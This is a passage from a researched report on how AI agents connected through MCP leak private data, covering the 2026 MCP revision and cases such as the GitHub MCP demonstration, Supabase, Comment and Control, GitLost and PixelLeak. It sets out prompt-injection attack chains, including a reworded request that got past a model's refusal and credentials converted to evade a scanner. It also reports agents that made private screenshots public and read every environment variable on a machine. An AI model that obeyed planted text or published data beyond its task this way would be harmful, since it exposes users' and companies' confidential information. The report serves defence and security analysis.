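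If the maintainers adopt the new labels, servers will still be able to supply false ones. Hungerford and colleagues suggest that if a proposed annotation's value depends on its being true, it is a contract, and something other than an annotation should enforce it. An egress label fails this test if it is the only barrier against a leak. It could still help prevent accidental leaks from combining tools, which can happen even when every server labels its tools accurately. In LayerX's demonstration, accurate labels on the calendar and the command tool would have given the host a reason to stop and ask for confirmation.

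### The specification of 28 July 2026

The July specification is the largest revision of MCP since its launch, according to the protocol's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The revision was meant mainly to make servers easier to run at scale, and its effects on data leaks are mixed.

The biggest change made the protocol stateless, so every request contains all the information the server needs to interpret it. Previously, a client and server could set up a protocol session with an identifier that an attacker might steal. The revision removed these sessions, and Akamai, a network security company, lists the end of session hijacking as a benefit. But the trifecta depends on the conversation in the host, which still holds every server's results in one context.

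A server that has to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now gives the model an identifier called a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary input on the next call. The maintainers describe this as an improvement in their Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, because the model can see the handle and use it with several tools. But a deceived agent can also send the handle to an attacker. The security guidance therefore forbids servers that use authorization from accepting a handle as proof of identity, and recommends tying each handle to the user it was made for. Servers with no login can't do this, so anyone who has the handle can use it. The maintainers recommend that these servers use handles that are hard to guess and expire. If the agent leaks a handle, only the expiry helps, because the attacker doesn't need to guess it.

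Two smaller changes let more of the network see or store what passes between client and server. First, a request must now include the tool's name in its headers, so a company's gateway can block a tool without reading the rest of the message. A server can also have the client copy chosen inputs into the headers, where intermediaries can read them. The maintainers warn developers not to do this with passwords or personal data. The second change requires servers to mark lists and documents as "public" or "private" to show whether a shared cache may keep a copy. A server that wrongly marks a confidential document as public could expose it even if the model makes no mistake.

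The revision also phases out one potential leak. A feature called sampling lets a server ask the host's model to write something for it, and the server can request that the host include context from all the connected servers. The maintainers have deprecated both sampling and that option, so new software shouldn't use them, but they will keep working for at least twelve months.

The changes to authorization are mostly meant to keep access tokens from reaching the wrong parties. A host may deal with several login services, and an attacker who runs one of them could trick a client into sending it a code or token from another. Clients must now check which service a login response came from, if the response identifies it, before using the code it contains. They also may not reuse their own credentials with a different service. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes these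 changes as refinements of established practice. The rule that ties each token to one server was already in the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification of June 2025.

These rules would not have protected Maria's contract price, because every token in that session was valid and went to the right server. The specification has a section on the confused deputy, but it covers a narrower case than the one Hardy described, in which an MCP server connects many clients to another company's service under a single identity and an attacker exploits a consent the user gave earlier. The remedy is to ask for the user's consent again for each new client. The section doesn't address a model that misuses authority its user actually granted. One clarification may even increase that authority over a long task. When a server refuses a request for lack of permission, the client should request a new token that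 combines the missing permission with all those it requested before.

The July release also made MCP Apps an official extension of the protocol. These let a server supply an interactive page, such as a form or a chart, for the host to display inside the conversation. *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification* (Reyes, 2026) explains that the host shows the page in a sandboxed frame and that servers declare their page templates in advance so that hosts can review them. The page's tool calls go through the same channel as ordinary ones, which keeps them visible to the host. But SecurityWeek warns that the pages bring familiar browser risks, such as stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker saves a script on a server and it later runs in another user's browser. As with the images in EchoLeak, the risk depends largely on which addresses the host lets the frame contact.

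Akamai argues that the new design leaves developers entirely responsible for building the critical security boundaries. "Entirely" is too strong, because the rules on tokens are compulsory, but it is accurate for the boundary between one server's data and another server's inputs. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification of November 2025 acknowledged that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", referring to principles such as user consent and data privacy. The July revision still only recommends that clients ask users to confirm sensitive operations and show them a tool's inputs. The accompanying guidance requires a host that offers one-click installation to show the user the exact command it will run and get approval first, but only recommends running the installed server in a sandbox. A host could therefore follow every requirement and still put a calendar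 and an unsandboxed command tool in the same session.

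## Leaks through comments, public issues and shared documents

An attacker can collect stolen data without running a server if the agent can publish it somewhere the attacker can read. Suppose Maria's company has an online help desk where suppliers open tickets about late payments, and her assistant posts the replies. An impostor opens a ticket that contains instructions for the assistant. The assistant follows them, looks up a competitor's contract prices and includes them in its reply. The impostor then logs in and reads the reply, as any supplier would.

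The reply is a write action, a tool call that creates or changes something other people may see. Commenting on a document and changing who can open it are also write actions. A write action leaks data when it exposes something private to a person who shouldn't have it, and the model may know little about who will see it. For example, a tool for answering tickets might take only a ticket number and some text, so the model can't tell from these inputs who can read the answer.

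A filter on destinations won't detect the leak, because the assistant has contacted only the help desk, as its job requires. The same problem arises on GitHub, where a company's private code and the public pages on which strangers comment share one domain. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which explains the security design of one of its agent products, warns that a deceived agent could hide secrets in public issues (bug reports or requests on a project's page), pull requests and comments. To stop this, a filter would have to check what the agent is posting and who can read the page.

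A public comment exposes the stolen data to everyone, whereas in EchoLeak it went only to the attacker's server. However, the victim at least has a chance of finding a public comment.

### Who can read the result

The table shows the usual behaviour of GitHub for the first four actions and of common office software for the rest. Settings vary, and administrators can change many of them.

| Write action | Who can read the result | Who gets a notification | What remains after deletion |
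|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on a public issue | Anyone | People in the discussion and those watching the repository, often by email with the full text | The emails, and copies in search engines and archives |
| New public issue | Anyone | People watching the repository, and anyone the issue mentions or is assigned to | The same copies; most contributors can close an issue but not delete it |
| Pull request to a public repository | Anyone, even if nobody accepts the change | People watching the repository and any reviewers | Nearly everything: users can close a pull request, but only GitHub's staff can remove it |
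| New public repository | Anyone | Usually nobody directly, though followers may see it in their feeds | Any copies that other people have made |
| Ticket reply | The customer, anyone copied in and the support staff | The customer, usually by email | The email |
| Document sharing link | Anyone with the link, or a narrower group, depending on the setting | Usually nobody, unless the agent shares the document with named people | Downloads and copies; the link itself stops working |
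| Calendar invitation | The guests, and often colleagues who can see their calendars | Every guest, usually by email | The invitation email |

Notifications can make a leak irreversible within seconds. If an attacker is watching a repository, GitHub emails them the text of each new comment, and deleting the comment a minute later doesn't delete the email. A sharing link may stay open for months because nobody received a message about it. An attacker would still need the link, so a deceived agent would have to send it to them or share the document directly with their account.

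Making leaked data private again is no more reliable than deleting it. TechSpot's *Chatbots are surfacing data from GitHub repositories that are set to private* describes repositories that had been public long enough for other systems to copy them. If an agent publishes a password or an access token, the owner has to replace it, but there is no way to replace a leaked salary or unreleased design. Agents also publish sensitive data without any attacker involved. Glow's *PixelLeak* traced thousands of internal screenshots on GitHub to coding agents.

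### The GitHub MCP demonstration

On 26 May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, showed how one public issue could expose a user's private repositories. Their test, described in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), used the Claude Desktop application and GitHub's official MCP server. The test account had a public repository, which held a Pacman game, and several private repositories, which held personal projects and information about the account's owner. The MCP server used the owner's account, so Claude could read the private repositories too.

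Acting as the attacker, the researchers filed an issue on the Pacman project. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, they praised the game and asked for more information about its author in the README (the page that introduces a project) and a list of the author's other repositories. They also claimed that the author didn't care about privacy. Anyone viewing the issue could read this text.

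The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, a new model at the time, to look at the open issues in the public repository. Claude made a series of tool calls:

1. It went through the issues until it reached the planted one, which put the attacker's text into its context.
2. It read from the private repositories, which added their contents to the same context.
3. It wrote some of what it had found into a new version of the README.
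4. It opened a pull request in the public repository, proposing the new README.

The project would have changed only if its owner had accepted the pull request, but as heise online points out, everyone could already read the request. It revealed the name of a private project and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. A user who read these requests could have stopped the attack at the second step, when a question about a game's bug reports led Claude to open private repositories. Invariant Labs reports that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop monitoring individual actions. This is understandable, because handling a page of issues can take dozens of calls. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* adds that confirmation protects users only if they check all the details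 of every action. At the fourth step, the user would have had to read the entire proposed README.

### A flaw in the server or a careless set-up?

Invariant Labs called its finding a critical vulnerability affecting the GitHub MCP server, but said the server's code was not at fault. It argued that the tools had worked correctly and that the danger came from an agent using them after reading a stranger's text. It concluded that GitHub alone could not solve the problem by changing the server, and that any agent using the server was exposed, whatever its model. The demonstration doesn't support such a broad claim about models, because it used only one and Invariant Labs gave no success rate.

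Others thought the finding was less new than it sounded. DevClass agreed that everything had worked as designed and described the attack as prompt injection, which the industry had known about for more than two and a half years. Heise online attributed the leak partly to people using AI systems recklessly. On this view, the user's main mistake was giving the agent a token with too much access. If the token had been limited to the Pacman repository, the agent would have had no private data to publish.

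This is correct, and such a token would barely limit someone who wants help with a single project, but it wouldn't suit a developer who wants the agent to work across several repositories. Invariant Labs, which sells software for controlling agents, proposed letting the agent switch tasks but use only one repository per session. Neither remedy requires fixing the server's code, so the critics and Invariant Labs agreed more than readers of their headlines might think.

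GitHub has since added two protections to its server, but neither would have stopped this attack. In August, it added a scan for passwords and tokens to its remote server (GitHub, 2025), but a salary doesn't look like either. In December, it announced that the server now removes invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests before the model receives them (GitHub, 2025), but the planted text was in plain view.

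The December release also added an optional lockdown mode, which would have stopped the demonstrated attack. In this mode, the server withholds text in public repositories written by anyone without push access, meaning permission to change the code directly. An agent that tries to read an issue by such a person gets an error. Someone had suggested a similar filter soon after the demonstration, and DevClass called the idea "interesting but crude" because it would exclude many useful contributions. The user in the demonstration had asked about open issues, and many issues on public projects come from people without push access, so lockdown mode would also have prevented the agent from doing part of the task.

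GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, describes a bug in lockdown mode. When several people used the same copy of the server over the web, it ran everyone's lockdown queries with the first user's credentials.

### The Supabase support ticket

A write action can publish data even when the tool that performs it isn't designed for publishing. Supabase provides databases for app developers, and its MCP server lets an agent run commands on those databases. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) discussed an attack that General Analysis devised, in which a developer connected this server to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The developer's app kept customers' support messages in one table and access tokens for other services in another.

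The attacker filed a support ticket containing instructions for the agent. When the developer asked Cursor to list the latest tickets, the agent read the instructions, copied the tokens out of their table and inserted them into the table of support messages as a new message on the attacker's ticket. The attacker could then read the tokens by reopening the ticket. The insert leaked the tokens because the app showed that table's contents to customers, but the MCP server had no information about this and handled the insert as an ordinary database change.

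The database had row-level security, a set of rules about which records each user can see, so a customer could not have read the tokens directly. General Analysis said that the agent's connection bypassed these rules, while Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replied that they remain fully enforced under MCP. The disagreement is mostly about wording, because Supabase acknowledged that an MCP server can have higher privileges than an ordinary user and that this one did. The rules still restricted the customer, but the customer could get the agent, a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, to read what the rules protected.

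Willison noted that Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only mode, which would have prevented the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket. Supabase considers prompt injection the main concern even in that mode, because planted text can still make the model reveal private records in its answer. Another tool in the same session could then send those records to an outsider.

Supabase said in September 2025 that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. It had tried adding warnings to query results, telling the model to ignore any commands in them, and using other models to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Its main advice was to connect agents to test data and never to production data (the live records of a working app).

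The company had at first disputed the set-up, saying no security team would approve it. It then recognised that many of its customers have no security team and build their apps directly on live databases. This is also a good answer to the charge of recklessness in the GitHub case. If a product makes a dangerous set-up easy, many people will use it, and the supplier has to design for them.

Supabase had no hosted MCP server at the time of that response but has since introduced one. In the set-up instructions, Supabase tells developers to read the security guidance first, but the basic configuration there contains only the server's address, without the settings that limit the agent to read-only access or to one project.

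### Comment and Control

In both demonstrations, a person had to ask the agent to read the attacker's text, but many agents now start automatically. GitHub's automation system, GitHub Actions, runs a job whenever a chosen event occurs, such as someone opening a pull request. If the job includes an agent, an attacker can start the agent by causing the event.

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan showed that this worked against agents from three companies. Guan named the method Comment and Control, after the "command and control" servers that criminals use to direct malware, because GitHub served the same purpose. The attacker wrote instructions on GitHub, and the agent followed them and published its credentials there for the attacker to read. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped test the method on the second and third agents. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code,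 Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three companies confirmed the findings.

| Agent | Where the attacker put the instructions | Where the credentials appeared | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Comment on the pull request, and the job's log | Paid $100, blocked one command and updated its documentation |
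| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Title of an issue and comments on it | Public comment on the issue | Paid $1,337 and added instructions to the model |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden part of an issue | File in a pull request | Paid $500 and called the problem a known limitation of the design |

The Claude agent, which reviewed proposed code for security problems, posted the credentials as if they were one of its findings. According to Guan's account, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), they also appeared in the log of the automated job, which few users check. An attacker could collect them there without leaving anything visible in the discussion, so a company that inspects only comments and issues would miss the theft.

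Copilot was the hardest of the three to attack. A person had to assign the issue to it, but that person would have seen only a harmless request, because GitHub hides certain parts of an issue when it displays the page. GitHub had also added three protections around the model, and each failed for a different reason:

- GitHub removed sensitive values from the environment in which Copilot ran commands, but other programs on the same machine still held them and Copilot could inspect those programs.
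- A scanner checked Copilot's changes for credentials before publication, but it looked for their usual format and the agent had converted them to another.
- A firewall limited the sites that Copilot could contact, but it had to permit GitHub, where the pull request went.

The file in the pull request was 158 kilobytes and contained four credentials. Sending it in web addresses, at 1,500 bytes each, would have taken more than 100 requests. Copilot published it in one normal operation, through a firewall that was working correctly.

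By default, GitHub Actions doesn't give a job its secrets when the pull request comes from a fork, which is an outsider's own copy of the repository. An outsider could therefore use the method against Claude Code Security Review only where the maintainers had overridden that default, as some do. The default doesn't cover issues, so it wouldn't protect an agent that responds to them.

The fixes leave much of the problem in place. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, but said that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It blocked the command that Guan had used but left the agent with others that a security reviewer doesn't need. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack still works in principle, though he had not attempted a full bypass of the fix. Google added instructions for the Gemini model to behave more carefully but left it with the same tools.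 GitHub closed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then reopened it after Guan supplied more evidence. GitHub said it was exploring ways to restrict access further.

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none of the companies published a security advisory or assigned the flaw a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software vulnerability. People running older versions may therefore not have known to update. Microsoft has also found that a related Anthropic tool, the Claude Code GitHub Action, could expose a job's secrets.

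Guan recommends giving each agent only the tools and credentials that its task requires. For example, an agent that summarises issues doesn't need a token that can change the repository. An agent can't publish credentials that aren't in its environment, even if it is completely deceived.

### GitLost

GitHub had adopted this principle for a newer product, GitHub Agentic Workflows. A team describes an automated job in plain language, and an agent running on Claude or Copilot carries it out. In a description of the design published a month before Guan's findings, GitHub assumes that the agent will try to misuse its access. The agent runs in an isolated container without access to passwords or tokens, and separate components connect it to the model and to MCP servers. A firewall restricts its internet access.

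The agent also can't write to GitHub directly. It submits its proposed comments, issues and pull requests to a holding area. After the agent has finished, ordinary software checks them before GitHub publishes any. The software allows only the types of action that the team has chosen, limits their number, and removes secrets and other unwanted content.

In July 2026 Sasi Levi of Noma Labs, Noma Security's research group, showed in *GitLost* that an agent in this system could still publish private data. The agent's workflow started whenever someone was assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and could reply with a comment. The team that set up the workflow had also let the agent read the organisation's other repositories, public and private.

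The researchers filed an issue that looked like a sales executive's follow-up to a customer meeting. Among other things, it asked for the contents of README files in other repositories. An automated process assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the files and posted them in a public comment. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the comment contained one README from a private repository and one from a public repository. The agent had also tried a third repository, which was public and had no README.

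Unlike the attack in Comment and Control, this one required no credentials in the agent's environment and no suspicious commands. The agent read a file it had permission to read and posted a comment it had permission to post. The checks on its output were poorly suited to preventing this. Any reasonable limit on comments would allow a single one, and a private README can be ordinary prose, with nothing that a secret scanner is designed to remove. The firewall couldn't help either, because the comment went to GitHub, where the agent was supposed to post.

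Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Copilot refused the planted request when it appeared alone. After repeated attempts, the researchers found that a small change in wording led the model to treat the request as part of its existing task and comply. An attacker can repeat such attempts with little effort wherever filing an issue starts the agent, though each failed attempt leaves a public issue behind.

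Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. Expert Insights describes it as an over-permissioned workflow combined with a guardrail that the researchers could bypass with the right wording. The second description fits the evidence better, because the leak required a team to give one agent all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Noma tested this on its own repositories, and nobody has shown how many real organisations have configured an agent this way. The leaked file was a README, which is usually among the less sensitive files in a repository, although the same permission would have let the agent read others.

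It is also unclear whether a stranger could carry out the attack under GitHub's default settings. GitHub's documentation describes a filter that removes text by untrusted authors before the agent sees it. In public repositories, the filter is on by default and admits issues only from the repository's owner, members of the organisation and invited collaborators. An issue filed by a member would pass, so a test on a company's own repositories doesn't show what an outsider could do. The filter acts on text the agent fetches through its GitHub tools, so it might not cover issue text that a workflow inserts directly into the prompt.

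Teams also have good reasons to relax the filter. GitHub's documentation suggests a lower threshold for sorting community contributions and none for detecting spam, because the agent needs to receive these messages to sort them. It advises teams that remove the threshold to review the agent's output before applying it. A maintainer can also admit individual issues by labeling them after reading them, which adds human review but reduces automation.

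Noma told GitHub about the attack before publishing it. In July, The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that there was no code fix and that GitHub's documentation still lacked a warning Noma had proposed about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub did not respond to questions from the news site The Register. In March, however, GitHub had announced plans for controls that depend on whether a repository is public or private. Such a control could stop an agent that has read a private README from commenting in public, even if the comment looks harmless.

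## Leaks that happen without an attacker

An agent can also publish private data while doing what its user asked, even when no attacker has planted text for it to read. This can happen when a task requires sharing something, the private way to share it is missing or broken, and the agent has permission to use a public one.

Suppose Maria asks her assistant to send a colleague some engineering drawings, and the mail system rejects the attachment as too large. The assistant uploads the drawings to the company's file store, creates a link that works for anyone, and emails it to the colleague. The colleague opens the drawings and the assistant tells Maria it sent them, so she may never learn that strangers can use the link too.

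### PixelLeak

On 29 September 2026 the security company Glow reported that coding agents had been making this kind of mistake on GitHub, a problem it called PixelLeak. Its researchers found more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 public repositories, from developers at more than 300 organisations. Glow didn't name the organisations, but they included one of the world's largest technology companies, a leading AI laboratory and a Fortune 500 travel company.

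Each case Glow investigated began with a routine request from a developer who had changed the look of a screen and wanted an agent to show reviewers the result. On GitHub, the natural place for screenshots is the pull request description, where a person can add them in a web browser. Coding agents usually work from the command line, where GitHub's own tool, gh, could write only text until 1 September. Developers had been asking GitHub to change this since 2020, according to The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026).

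Storing the images in the private repository and linking to them from the description also failed, because GitHub fetches linked images anonymously. An image in a private repository appears broken even to a reviewer with access to it, while one in a public repository displays correctly. An agent that tested only whether its screenshots displayed would therefore have chosen the public copies.

The agents put the images in separate public repositories, usually under the developer's own account. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to check a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent did so, then created a public repository and posted screenshots containing a utility company's billing records. Anyone could still download the screenshots when Glow contacted the manufacturer.

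### The laboratory test

Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code running Opus 5. The researchers gave it a private repository containing a Minesweeper game and asked it to change the header's colour and show the result. The agent created a new public repository for two screenshots.

In its recorded reasoning, the agent required that reviewers be able to see the images and that there be "nothing but index.html in the repo". It decided that it could meet both requirements only by hosting the images elsewhere. The agent knew that the original repository was private and had decided not to use it for that reason. In the reasoning that Glow published, the agent considered whether reviewers could see the images, but not whether anyone else could.

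The agent could instead have saved the screenshots on the developer's computer and asked the developer to add them in a browser. A way to upload them privately from the command line may also have existed by then. ecosyste.ms' *gh-attach* (2026) lists a third-party tool, created in April, for uploading images to pull requests so that only people with access to the repository can see them. A developer would have had to find and decide to trust this tool.

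Glow considers the agent's reasoning representative of many of the affected organisations. The test shows that a capable, recent model can make this mistake without being deceived, but one run isn't enough to estimate how often it happens. The requirement to keep other files out of the repository may also have made a public workaround more likely than it would be in ordinary work.

### How the habit spread

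At about a third of the affected organisations, developers were running gitshot, a small open-source program that publishes screenshots for code review. Glow says that at several large organisations, the agent itself found gitshot and used it to get around the limit on attachments. More than 100 public accounts leaked internal work through the program. One belonged to someone at a financial services firm. Its images included a withdrawal screen for a named client, and two recordings showed how staff move money.

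At a software company, agents working for several engineers began posting screenshots publicly in early July. The practice spread through shared instructions. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads and follows, and were using it on every development ticket. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, and written summaries of features that were weeks or months from release.

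The skill turned one bad workaround into standard procedure. An agent that loaded it no longer had to work out how to get around the missing upload feature, so it had less reason to consider whether a public repository was appropriate. A filter on text from outsiders wouldn't have removed the skill, because it came from the company's own agents.

### Why the companies missed it

In 93% of the cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username. A company that audits only its own GitHub organisation won't find those images. The agent ran on the developer's laptop and posted to a personal account, so the manufacturer's security team had no reason to come across them.

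Automated scanners were poorly suited to the problem because they search text for passwords and other secrets, and a scanner that can't read images will miss a password in a screenshot. People may also have trouble finding some of the images. If an agent attaches them to a release, GitHub's way of distributing a finished version of a project, the repository's list of files can look empty.

Glow advises companies to start by checking the personal accounts of people who contribute to their private repositories, including former employees. It also recommends replacing any credentials that are legible in the images. For prevention, Glow told companies that they can configure most agents not to work unattended (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*). This helps only if the developer who approves the agent's actions notices that the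 new repository is public.

### How reliable the count is

All the figures come from Glow, which sells software that it says can stop agents from doing this. The Hacker News points out that Glow hasn't published how it found or counted the images. This makes it hard to judge how Glow distinguished an agent's uploads from a developer's. An agent that uses a developer's account appears on GitHub under the developer's name. Coding agents tend to leave recognisable patterns in their pull requests that can identify them with some confidence, but Glow hasn't said whether it relied on such patterns.

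The gitshot cases are the most doubtful, because if a developer installed the program and told an agent to use it, the developer chose the public route, whether or not they realised it was public. Glow's report doesn't say how many of the gitshot images came from agents that had found the program themselves.

The average of about 43 images per organisation is also a poor guide to a typical company, because the software company with the shared skill uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings. Nobody knows how many times agents faced the same obstacle and handled it safely, so the failure rate is unknown. Glow hasn't said whether anyone besides its own researchers downloaded the images.

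The explanation of how the leaks happened is better supported than the count. GitHub has confirmed that its tool could not upload images, and in the laboratory test an agent responded to that limit by creating a public repository.

Other security companies have reported leaks connected with AI coding tools, though it is less clear in these cases that an agent chose to make anything public. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items built with AI tools, of which about 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. Many of the people involved had no security training and published internal tools without basic access controls.

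GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked credentials, found that code changes made with AI assistance exposed secrets at twice the rate of changes by human developers in 2025. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) gives this figure in an AI-generated summary, along with a total of nearly 29 million exposed secrets, which is not a count of secrets leaked by AI. The doubled rate might partly reflect who uses these tools and for what kind of project.

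### GitHub's fix

On 1 September 2026, GitHub added an option to gh that uploads images and videos to issues, pull requests and comments (GitHub, 2026). An agent can now include a screenshot in a private pull request without creating a public repository for it. GitHub presented the option as a convenience for developers and their agents and didn't mention leaks in its announcement. Glow began notifying the affected organisations eight days later, so those notices can't have prompted the change.

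The new option removes the obstacle behind PixelLeak, but only for people who update gh. It isn't available on GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run on their own machines. It also doesn't affect images that are already public. An agent with an old skill may keep following the old procedure until somebody edits the skill file.

The option may also conflict with good security practice. GitHub lists two kinds of access token that work with it, and neither is the fine-grained kind that an owner can limit to particular repositories. A team that has given its agent a fine-grained token may find that the agent still can't attach a screenshot. But the token's limits could also stop the agent from creating a public repository as a workaround.

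### The missing configuration file

A missing file can have a similar effect to a missing upload feature. In *'I leaked secrets'* (TechRadar, 22 November 2026), Udinmwen reports that a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review and responded by collecting all the variables on the computer. These were presumably environment variables, settings that programs read when they start and that often include passwords. The assistant exposed live production passwords and access tokens for a human resources system. It had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions, and later admitted to the leak.

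The story appears to come from a security vendor, since TechRadar tagged it with NordLayer AI Scout, a product name. The case is good evidence that an agent can read far more secrets than its task needs, but not that the passwords left the organisation. The headline and summary describe a leak but don't identify any outside recipient. The assistant's admission doesn't settle the matter, because a model can call something a leak without any information about where the data went.

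An agent can send a password outside the company just by reading it. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the software sends everything the agent reads to those servers in the next prompt. The password may also remain in a session log. Whether this counts as exfiltration depends on whether the company has agreed to let the model's developer handle such data, but replacing the password would be sensible either way.

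Udinmwen attributes the problem partly to agents' lack of "institutional memory", which leads them to ignore earlier warnings. An agent that starts a session with an empty context has no record of the previous day's correction unless someone saved it. By contrast, the software company's agents in PixelLeak had learned to post screenshots publicly and saved that practice.

### Contextual integrity

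In PixelLeak, the billing records were confidential, but the reviewers were supposed to see them. Sorting data into "secret" and "public" therefore doesn't explain what went wrong. A rule against ever sharing screens that showed the records would have prevented the leak, but also the review.

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, is more useful here. Under this theory, sharing information respects privacy when the sharing fits the norms of the setting the information came from. A doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's illness but may not tell the patient's employer. The theory describes each flow of information by five elements, which the table lists for the manufacturer's billing screen.

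| Element | What the developer wanted | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the information is about | A utility company | The same |
| Who sends it | The developer, through the agent | The same |
| Who receives it | The reviewers | Anyone |
| What kind of information it is | Billing records | The same |
| On what terms | In confidence, to check a fix | No restrictions |

The image is the same in both flows and only the recipients and terms differ, so a filter that examines only the image can't tell the flows apart. The table also includes the utility company, whose records became public even though it had no part in the developer's request.

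To apply the theory, an agent has to know who will receive the information and what the norms are. Often it doesn't know who the recipients are, for example when a ticketing tool doesn't show who reads the replies. In Glow's test, the agent chose to make the new repository public, so it did know, and more information about the audience might not have helped. The norms are even harder to know, because companies leave many of them unwritten. An employee may know not to show an unreleased feature to outsiders without ever having read a rule about it.

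Contextual integrity also gives less guidance where people haven't settled on a norm. For example, companies differ on whether an agent may send a production password to the developer of its model. The theory helps frame that question, but each company has to decide the answer itself.

Testing whether agents respect such norms is more complicated than counting successful attacks. A good test would specify the audience and give the agent a task that requires some private details but not others. It would also have to measure whether the agent completed the task, since an agent that shared nothing would get a perfect privacy score. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian counted unrequested messages, which is slightly different, because an unrequested message may be harmless and a requested one may reveal too much.

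### Why removing untrusted content is not enough

Removing untrusted content breaks the lethal trifecta but doesn't prevent accidental leaks. If Maria's assistant read only messages from her colleagues, it could still create an open link to the drawings. Likewise, a detector for planted instructions would have found nothing in a developer's request for screenshots.

Security teams already have a category for this kind of harm, the insider threat. McDaniel (2026), in *AI Insider Threat*, argues that agents fit the standard definitions, which depend on access and don't require malice. The US cybersecurity agency CISA includes harm that insiders cause "intentionally or unintentionally", and the standards body NIST covers insiders who act "wittingly or unwittingly". The comparison is useful because companies already limit what trusted employees can do by mistake. An equivalent limit for an agent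 would be a login that can't create public repositories. In Glow's test, this would have blocked the agent's workaround despite its faulty reasoning.

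## Malicious MCP servers, tools and models

In PixelLeak, the tools worked as intended and the agent made the mistake. Data can also leak because an MCP server, tool or model that the user installed is malicious or faulty.

The freight server that gives Maria's assistant shipping quotes could steal data in three ways. If the company that runs the server is dishonest, it can keep everything the assistant sends, including a contract price in the free-text note. The company can also write the tool's description so that the model sends more data than a quote requires, or misuses a tool from another server. If the freight tool is a program on Maria's computer, its code can read her files without involving the model.

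### postmark-mcp

In September 2025 a developer published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. It let agents send email through Postmark, an email service for apps. The security company Koi discovered that, from version 1.0.16, one added line of code sent a blind copy of every email to an address on a domain that appeared to belong to the developer. Koi called the package the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

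Koi says that the developer copied the package's code from Postmark's official repository, added the line and published the result under the same name. Postmark confirmed that the package was an impersonation and said it had not put its own MCP server on npm before the incident. A public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), also dates the malicious behaviour to version 1.0.16.

The server added the extra recipient after the model had passed it the email, then returned a confirmation that the email had been sent, so nothing in the model's context showed the theft. A user who checked every email before approving it would have seen nothing wrong either. A firewall that let the server contact only Postmark wouldn't have stopped the copies, because they were sent through Postmark along with the originals.

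Koi guessed that the package had exposed 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day from about 300 organisations. It assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each at a different organisation that sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* gives a total of 1,643 downloads, little more than one week's worth at that rate. It also reports that the package appeared on 15 September and turned malicious two days later. Koi says developers had come to depend on the tool over 15 clean versions, but these dates leave only two days for that to happen. Neither Koi nor Postmark named a victim.

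The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch. This stopped new installations, but existing copies would have kept sending emails to the developer until users removed them.

### Asana's bug

A server can expose data by accident. Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it found a bug that could have let the server's users see information from other companies' accounts. UpGuard (2025), which quotes Asana's notice to customers, reports that the bug affected projects, teams, tasks and other items, within the limits of the user's permissions. Asana said that it had not been hacked, and there was no indication that anyone had viewed another company's data. According to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*, the bug affected about 1,000 of the company's more than 130,000 paying customers.

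Asana took the server offline and fixed the bug, but didn't notify the affected customers until 16 June. Until then, its status page described the outage as "maintenance" (copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana*, 2025). Customers had to reconnect to the server themselves when it returned on 17 June.

Asana also asked customers to review the data they had obtained from the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs. This is harder when an agent read the data, because it may have put another company's task into a summary or message where nobody would recognise the source.

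A cautious company would probably have approved this server, because it came from the firm that already held the data. Asana hosted the server, so customers couldn't inspect its code or stay on an earlier version. UpGuard recommends strict separation between customers and detailed logs of every request. Only Asana could have provided the separation, but customers could request such logs from Asana to check whether their data had been exposed.

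### Tool poisoning

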